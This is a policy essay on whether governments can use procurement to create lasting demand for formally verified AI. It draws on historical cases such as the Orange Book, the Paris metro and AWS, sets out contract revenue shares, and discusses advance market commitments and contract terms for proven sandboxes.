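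The practical reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that an agency buying a model this year can test it but cannot buy a proof that it is truthful or unbiased. The agency can also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. A test that officials write and keep secret, as the Pentagon hopes to do with Mystic Depot, is harder to game than one the supplier runs on its own model. Testing is probably enough for drafting letters or searching regulations, because staff can correct the letters and the GSA clause lets an agency suspend the model when it finds a problem.

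The reply is weak for an autonomous weapon, since nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. For such a weapon, a ministry would do better to demand a proof about the software around the model, for example that no command reaches the trigger without an officer's authorisation. The proof would hold even if the model had a fault that testing had missed, though the officer could still approve a bad target on the model's advice.

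## What made demand last and whether AI meets those conditions

None of the main American contract terms for AI requires a proof, so the best evidence on what keeps buyers paying for proofs comes from earlier cases. The table compares seven of them. Its last column covers demand for formal proof, except for chips, where most buyers pay for attack testing.

| Buyer | Property required | Who checked it | Who bore the loss | How often the product changed | Were waivers easy? | Did demand last? |
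|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military, Orange Book class A1 | The design obeys the secrecy rules | Government evaluators | The military | Faster than evaluators could work | Yes | No |
| Passport offices and card issuers | The chip resists skilled attackers | Private laboratories, reviewed by state agencies | Issuers, sometimes cardholders | Rarely, and often one layer at a time | No, where law requires a certificate | Yes |
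| British Ministry of Defence, 00-55 | The code meets a formal specification | The supplier, on SHOLIS | The armed forces | Rarely | Unclear | No, it ended after 13 years |
| RATP, Paris metro | Trains keep apart | The supplier and RATP's engineers | RATP and its passengers | Rarely, apart from track data | No sign of any | Yes |
| Airbus | Each function meets its written conditions | Airbus, under aviation regulators | Airbus, airlines and passengers | Occasionally | None needed, since proof was optional | Yes |
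| Amazon Web Services | The access engine matches its specification | Amazon's engineers | Amazon and its customers | Often | None needed, since Amazon set the rule | So far |
| DARPA and later users of seL4 | Programs stay in their compartments | Researchers and attack teams | Mostly military users | Occasionally | None needed, since no rule required it | Partly |

Bearing the loss from a failure was not enough to keep buyers demanding proof. The American and British militaries both stood to lose lives or secrets if their computers failed, yet both stopped demanding it. A buyer with much to lose has reason to want assurance, but may still think that tests or documents provide enough.

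The five conditions below are hypotheses, because they come from only seven cases, which were not chosen at random. A metro with formally verified software gets written about more than a bank that asked for a proof but gave up because of the price. The National Academies found that formally verified products tend to be critical, heavily used and fairly small, but they drew this from success stories, so we can't tell how many similar products never got a proof. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways.

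### Five conditions and the cases that strain them

The first condition is that someone can write down the property to be verified. A proof requires this, and RATP could do it by stating that two trains must never hold the same section of track. But a written property doesn't guarantee lasting demand: the Ministry of Defence could state when SHOLIS should sound an alarm, and its requirement for proof still ended. A market for assurance can also last without such a property. Nobody can completely specify what it means for a chip to resist every attacker, yet card issuers have paid laboratories for decades to attack their chips.

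Demand also seems to last longer when a product changes slowly, because the supplier can sell one proof for years. Amazon's access engine is the exception, since Amazon wanted a proof partly to let it change the engine more often. When its engineers add a feature, they can first prove that the new specification is compatible with the old one, then prove that the code meets the new one. Demand probably depends on reverification costing less than the checking it replaces, which can be achieved through slow change or well-maintained proofs.

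Technically able buyers know what they are paying for. RATP's engineers did, but the Ministry reviewed none of the SHOLIS proofs. Most passport offices could not evaluate a chip themselves, but they can rely on agencies such as Germany's BSI. So buyers can use outside experts, provided those experts don't depend on the supplier for their income. Buyers still have to decide which parts of a system need strong evidence, a skill the National Academies want the Pentagon's purchasing staff to learn.

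When many buyers share a requirement, they can split the cost of meeting it. Dozens of chips use the same protection profile, and Siemens sold its proven train software to several cities. Amazon, however, managed with itself as the only buyer. A shared requirement also doesn't guarantee sales. The Orange Book gave the whole American government a common set of requirements, but A1 systems still hardly sold.

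The last condition is that the proof covers its cost, either by saving money elsewhere or by allowing the maker to sell the product. Airbus and Siemens saved money by dropping unit tests, and makers of electronic-signature devices can't sell qualified devices without a certificate. EAL6 chips fit this condition less well, because their makers pay for a formal model that no rule requires, though it adds only pennies to the cost of each chip.

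This last condition fits the cases best. Where demand for proof lasted, the company paying for it could usually recover the money even if its customers did not value proof. The demand that ended had depended on officials continuing to require proof. A licence to operate is a less durable reason to pay for proof than a saving, because a government can change the rule, as Britain did in 2004.

### What a buyer could require of AI now

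Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to manage appointments without sending patient records elsewhere. It could require a proof that the sandbox, the software around the model, sends messages only to addresses on an approved list. Engineers can write this property down, and it still holds if the model is replaced, as long as the sandbox stays the same. Other hospitals, banks and ministries would want something similar. The hospital probably lacks staff to check the proof, so a national agency would have to check it.

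This is the kind of verified AI that best meets the conditions, and a buyer willing to accept few bids could require it now for a small component. The saving is the weak point, because no regulator yet excuses a hospital from other checks for having such a proof. Any saving would have to come from avoiding leaks or employing fewer people to watch the agent.

Buyers can also already have outputs checked against formal rules, which works best when the output is an action with labelled fields. An airline can require that software block every refund above $500 unless a manager has approved it, and that the supplier prove the blocking software correct. Prose answers are harder to check because a language model must first translate them into formal logic and may make mistakes. For these, the buyer should treat the product as an imperfect filter and ask for its error rates on the buyer's own questions.

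Proofs about a neural network suit a few specialised buyers. An aircraft maker could require a proof for a small network with numerical inputs, such as one that recommends a cruising altitude. Each retraining would need a new proof, though, and regulators currently keep networks out of the functions where a proof would replace the most testing. Nobody could honestly offer such a proof for a large language model's general behaviour.

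No supplier can currently provide a guarantee for a whole general-purpose system, whatever the price. A ministry would do better to pay for research than to require such a guarantee. If it required one, it would get either no bids or a promise the supplier could not keep, and it would then have to weaken the requirement, much as the GSA did with truthfulness.

### How much bargaining power governments have

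In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon will spend the full amount only if it takes up all its options, as Breaking Defense (2025) explained. It initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, according to the official award notice reproduced by the contract-data service HigherGov.

The agreements also last longer than a year. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement, and HigherGov lists the same length for OpenAI's, though the notice estimated completion by July 2026. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion at the time of the award. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion by September 2026. The table compares the award with both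 figures.

| Pentagon spending on OpenAI | Amount in a year | Share of $10 billion | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the money committed at the start | $2 million | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| The full ceiling, spread over two years | $100 million | 1% | 0.14% |
| The full ceiling, spent in one year | $200 million | 2% | 0.29% |

Anthropic's position is similar. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put its annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, so $100 million a year would be about 0.15 per cent of revenue. Losing the award would by itself hardly hurt either company.

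Later awards don't change this much. HigherGov (2025) lists a one-year, $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Having several suppliers does give the Pentagon some bargaining power, because it can drop one that refuses its terms.

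In the Orange Book years, too, the government market was probably too small to sustain high-assurance computers, and Lipner gives this as the main reason they failed. Two decades later, Ross Anderson counted a million government users against 500 million users of Windows and Office, or 0.2 per cent. That is a share of users, not of spending, but it is close to the Pentagon's possible share of OpenAI's revenue.

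Even a small customer can ask for something cheap. If a proven sandbox cost a supplier $32 million over four years, that would be $8 million a year, or 8 per cent of a $100 million annual contract. An AI company might agree to that, but it would not rebuild its main model for a contract worth 0.14 per cent of its revenue.

Governments have more power over the companies that build software around models. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) reports that Palantir earned $809 million from American government customers in the three months to June 2026, slightly more than the combined ceilings of all four 2025 AI awards. Here too, a contract's ceiling can exceed the money committed. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, has an Army agreement capped at $20 billion over ten years, but its president said that there was "no money attached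 to it". Still, a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter from government has good reason to accept a demand for proof, and its software is easier to prove things about than a language model.

### The case for procurement as a lever

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that procurement can make AI safer by rewarding suppliers who reduce risk. They give a formula for what an uncertain investment is worth to a cautious buyer:

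value = E − λ × σ,

where E is the expected return, σ measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is the buyer's dislike of that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects $10 million from an AI agent, with σ at $6 million and λ at 0.5. The agent is worth $7 million to the bank. If a proof ruled out some of the worst outcomes and lowered σ to $4 million, the value would rise to $8 million, and the bank should pay up to $1 million for the proof.

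The formula shows why a cautious buyer might pay more than an ordinary one, but it is hard to use. The bank would need to know how much a given proof lowers σ, and advocates of formal methods failed for decades to quantify that benefit. The formula also leaves out harms to other people unless the bank deliberately includes them, and those harms are a large part of the reason for wanting a lever.

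Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to the American military, with a budget of $916 billion, and to companies such as Walmart and Apple, whose standards change how their suppliers work. Most of the military's budget pays for things other than AI, so the figure overstates its power over AI companies. They also credit NASA's strict purchasing rules with improving electronics during the Apollo programme, but the federal regulations they describe took effect in 1984, long after the last Moon landing. In the early 1960s suppliers had every reason to meet the standards of defence and space programmes because those programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made, whereas no government buys anything like that share of AI.

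Another proposal is to copy a US procedure for medical devices, which lets a device reach the market faster if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. AI suppliers that met a set benchmark could face fewer obstacles in winning contracts. This resembles certification credit, which has worked for Airbus. A buyer could offer such credit by skipping part of its own security review when a supplier has a valid proof.

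A study of buildings provides better evidence that purchasing rules can affect private markets. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet environmental standards but required nothing of private developers. They tested whether developers still registered more projects under LEED, a private scheme that awards points for features such as energy efficiency.

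Cities that adopt such rules tend to be richer and greener, so their developers might have built green offices anyway. To reduce this problem, Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 cities that had rules with 180 that did not. They matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of environmental enthusiasm. Private developers in cities with a rule registered 2.1 more projects a year, an increase of about 30 per cent over the average. In neighbouring cities without a rule of their own, the increase was about 12 per cent.

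Simcoe and Toffel think the rules ended a stand-off in which developers were waiting for architects and builders to learn the standard, while architects and builders were waiting for customers. City governments became the first customers, and more professionals then gained LEED accreditation. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules mainly raised awareness. Unmeasured differences between the cities could still explain part of the result, and registering a project only declares an intention to seek certification.

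Verified AI may face a similar stand-off, in which buyers don't ask for proofs because few people can check them, and few people learn to check them because no buyer asks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make this argument about audits in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America and much of Asia in a decade, which they attribute to a lack of funded demand. One of the few published audits, of a system that predicts when Brazilian hospital patients will get worse, happened because a development bank commissioned it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, so it would gain if more funders required them.

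Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where government buys a small share, where the product brings the buyer few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. Standards for verified AI are not mature, but government accounts for perhaps a fraction of 1 per cent of a leading AI company's revenue, compared with 26 per cent of American spending on building maintenance and repair. A purchasing rule for AI would therefore probably have a smaller effect, unless it applied to a component that many private buyers already wanted.

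### Four objections

The oldest objection is that government demand produces a separate niche product, as it did with Honeywell's SCOMP. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for a proof about something the supplier's ordinary customers also use, such as the access engine that serves everyone on Amazon's cloud. A ministry that wants a special model, or a sandbox built for its own network, will have to pay for every reverification itself.

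Suppliers may also comply only on paper. According to the National Academies, Pentagon contracts have relied heavily on documents and tests, and the approval a finished system needs before use focuses on whether it has the right security features. Even paperwork can have some effect, though. The National Academies say President Biden's 2021 order, which led to the signed software forms, got more suppliers to adopt secure development practices, but they give no figures.

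A machine-checked proof is harder to fake than a form, but a supplier can still prove something trivial. Buyers can guard against this by starting from the harm they want to prevent. The National Academies give the example of an online shop that must never bill customers for things they did not buy. The shop needs strong evidence for the billing software and for whatever separates it from the rest of the site, but not for the search results and advertisements, which also keeps the cost down.

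Strict requirements tend to favour large companies. Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that compliance costs keep some suppliers out. A $20 million proof would cost OpenAI about 0.03 per cent of its reported annual revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Governments could help by paying for the first proof of a shared component and publishing it, as happened in effect with seL4, though smaller companies would still have to prove their own additions.

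I find no complete answer to the last objection, that buyers put capability and speed first.

The Pentagon says it wants an "AI-first fighting force" (Miami Herald, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*). Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements because of their dispute over safety restrictions. In September the Army chose Palantir to replace nine ammunition-management systems after a six-week competition, which is too short for a supplier to start and finish a substantial proof.

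Budget deadlines add to the hurry. Observer cites a study of federal purchasing from 2004 to 2009, which found that agencies spent 8.7 per cent of their annual contract money in the last week of the year, almost five times the usual weekly rate. Information-technology projects bought in that week later received substantially lower quality ratings.

Suppliers can partly avoid the delay from verification by proving a component correct before the competition begins, and a well-maintained proof may speed up later changes, as Amazon claims. Neither helps with a buyer who believes a month's delay is more dangerous than a flaw.

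### Pooled requirements and advance market commitments

Governments already pool some of their AI purchases. In September 2026 the GSA announced a governmentwide agreement with discounted prices for ChatGPT. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees already have access and that about 23 million public-sector workers are now eligible. If all 23 million had licences at an invented price of $100 a year, the total would be $2.3 billion, or about 3 per cent of $70 billion. That is far more bargaining power than the Pentagon has alone. So far the government has used its bargaining power to get lower prices, and it would have to give up some of the discount to get a proof.

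Pooling works best when buyers need the same property verified. Defence ministries, hospitals and tax offices could all use a proof that an agent can't reach unapproved addresses. They would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a harmful answer.

An advance market commitment goes further, because the buyers promise money before the product exists. The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help supply these vaccines to poor countries. Companies had to supply a vaccine that met a published specification for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors paid an extra $3.50 for each of the early doses.

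The donors divided the money according to how much each company promised to supply, against a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year therefore qualified for

(30 ÷ 200) × $1.5 billion = $225 million.

At $3.50 a dose, that covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would supply over ten years. GSK and Pfizer agreed to these terms in 2010.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The commitment's contribution to these results is disputed. Kremer, who had long promoted such commitments, and his colleagues compare the vaccine with one for rotavirus, which had no commitment and took about five years longer to reach similar coverage. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive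 at best. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines before they signed, so the money probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that donors were overpaying companies that already made large profits from the same vaccines in rich countries.

The pneumococcal case is encouraging for proven software around a model, because the basic techniques exist and suppliers mainly need a reason to finish and maintain a product. It offers much less support for committing money to a guarantee for a whole AI system, because nobody yet knows how to produce such a guarantee.

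### What a contract for verified AI would have to specify

The contract would first have to name the exact software, hardware and settings the proof covers, the property it proves, and every assumption it relies on. For the hospital's agent, the contract would include the approved addresses and who may change them. The supplier should deliver the proof in a form the buyer can check with its own copy of the checking program. Someone independent should also read the specification and test it on realistic cases, because Amazon's proof was valid but initially used a slightly wrong specification.

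Payment should depend on upkeep as well as the first proof. A group of governments could cover the $20 million first proof by paying the hypothetical supplier $62,500 for each of its first 320 customers, then add $3 million each time it reverifies a yearly release. Customers should pay part of the price themselves, as countries did for the vaccines, so that the supplier can't collect the subsidy for a product nobody wants.

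Urgent security patches need their own rule. If the supplier had to finish a new proof before releasing a patch, customers would have to keep using software that attackers already knew how to break. The contract could allow an unproven patch for, say, 30 days, and let the customer withhold the next payment if the proof was still missing after that.

Finally, the contract should make waivers expensive. In the earlier example with 400 prospective buyers, the supplier had $28 million left to cover its $20 million proof if the buyers held to their requirement, and nothing if they waived it. If the buyers had to pay a fee of W million dollars for a waiver, the supplier would invest when its confidence p that they would hold firm satisfied

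28p + W(1 − p) > 20.

A $10 million fee lowers the confidence needed from 71 per cent to about 56 per cent, and a $15 million fee lowers it to about 38 per cent. The fee would also give officials a reason to decide before signing whether they wanted the proof.
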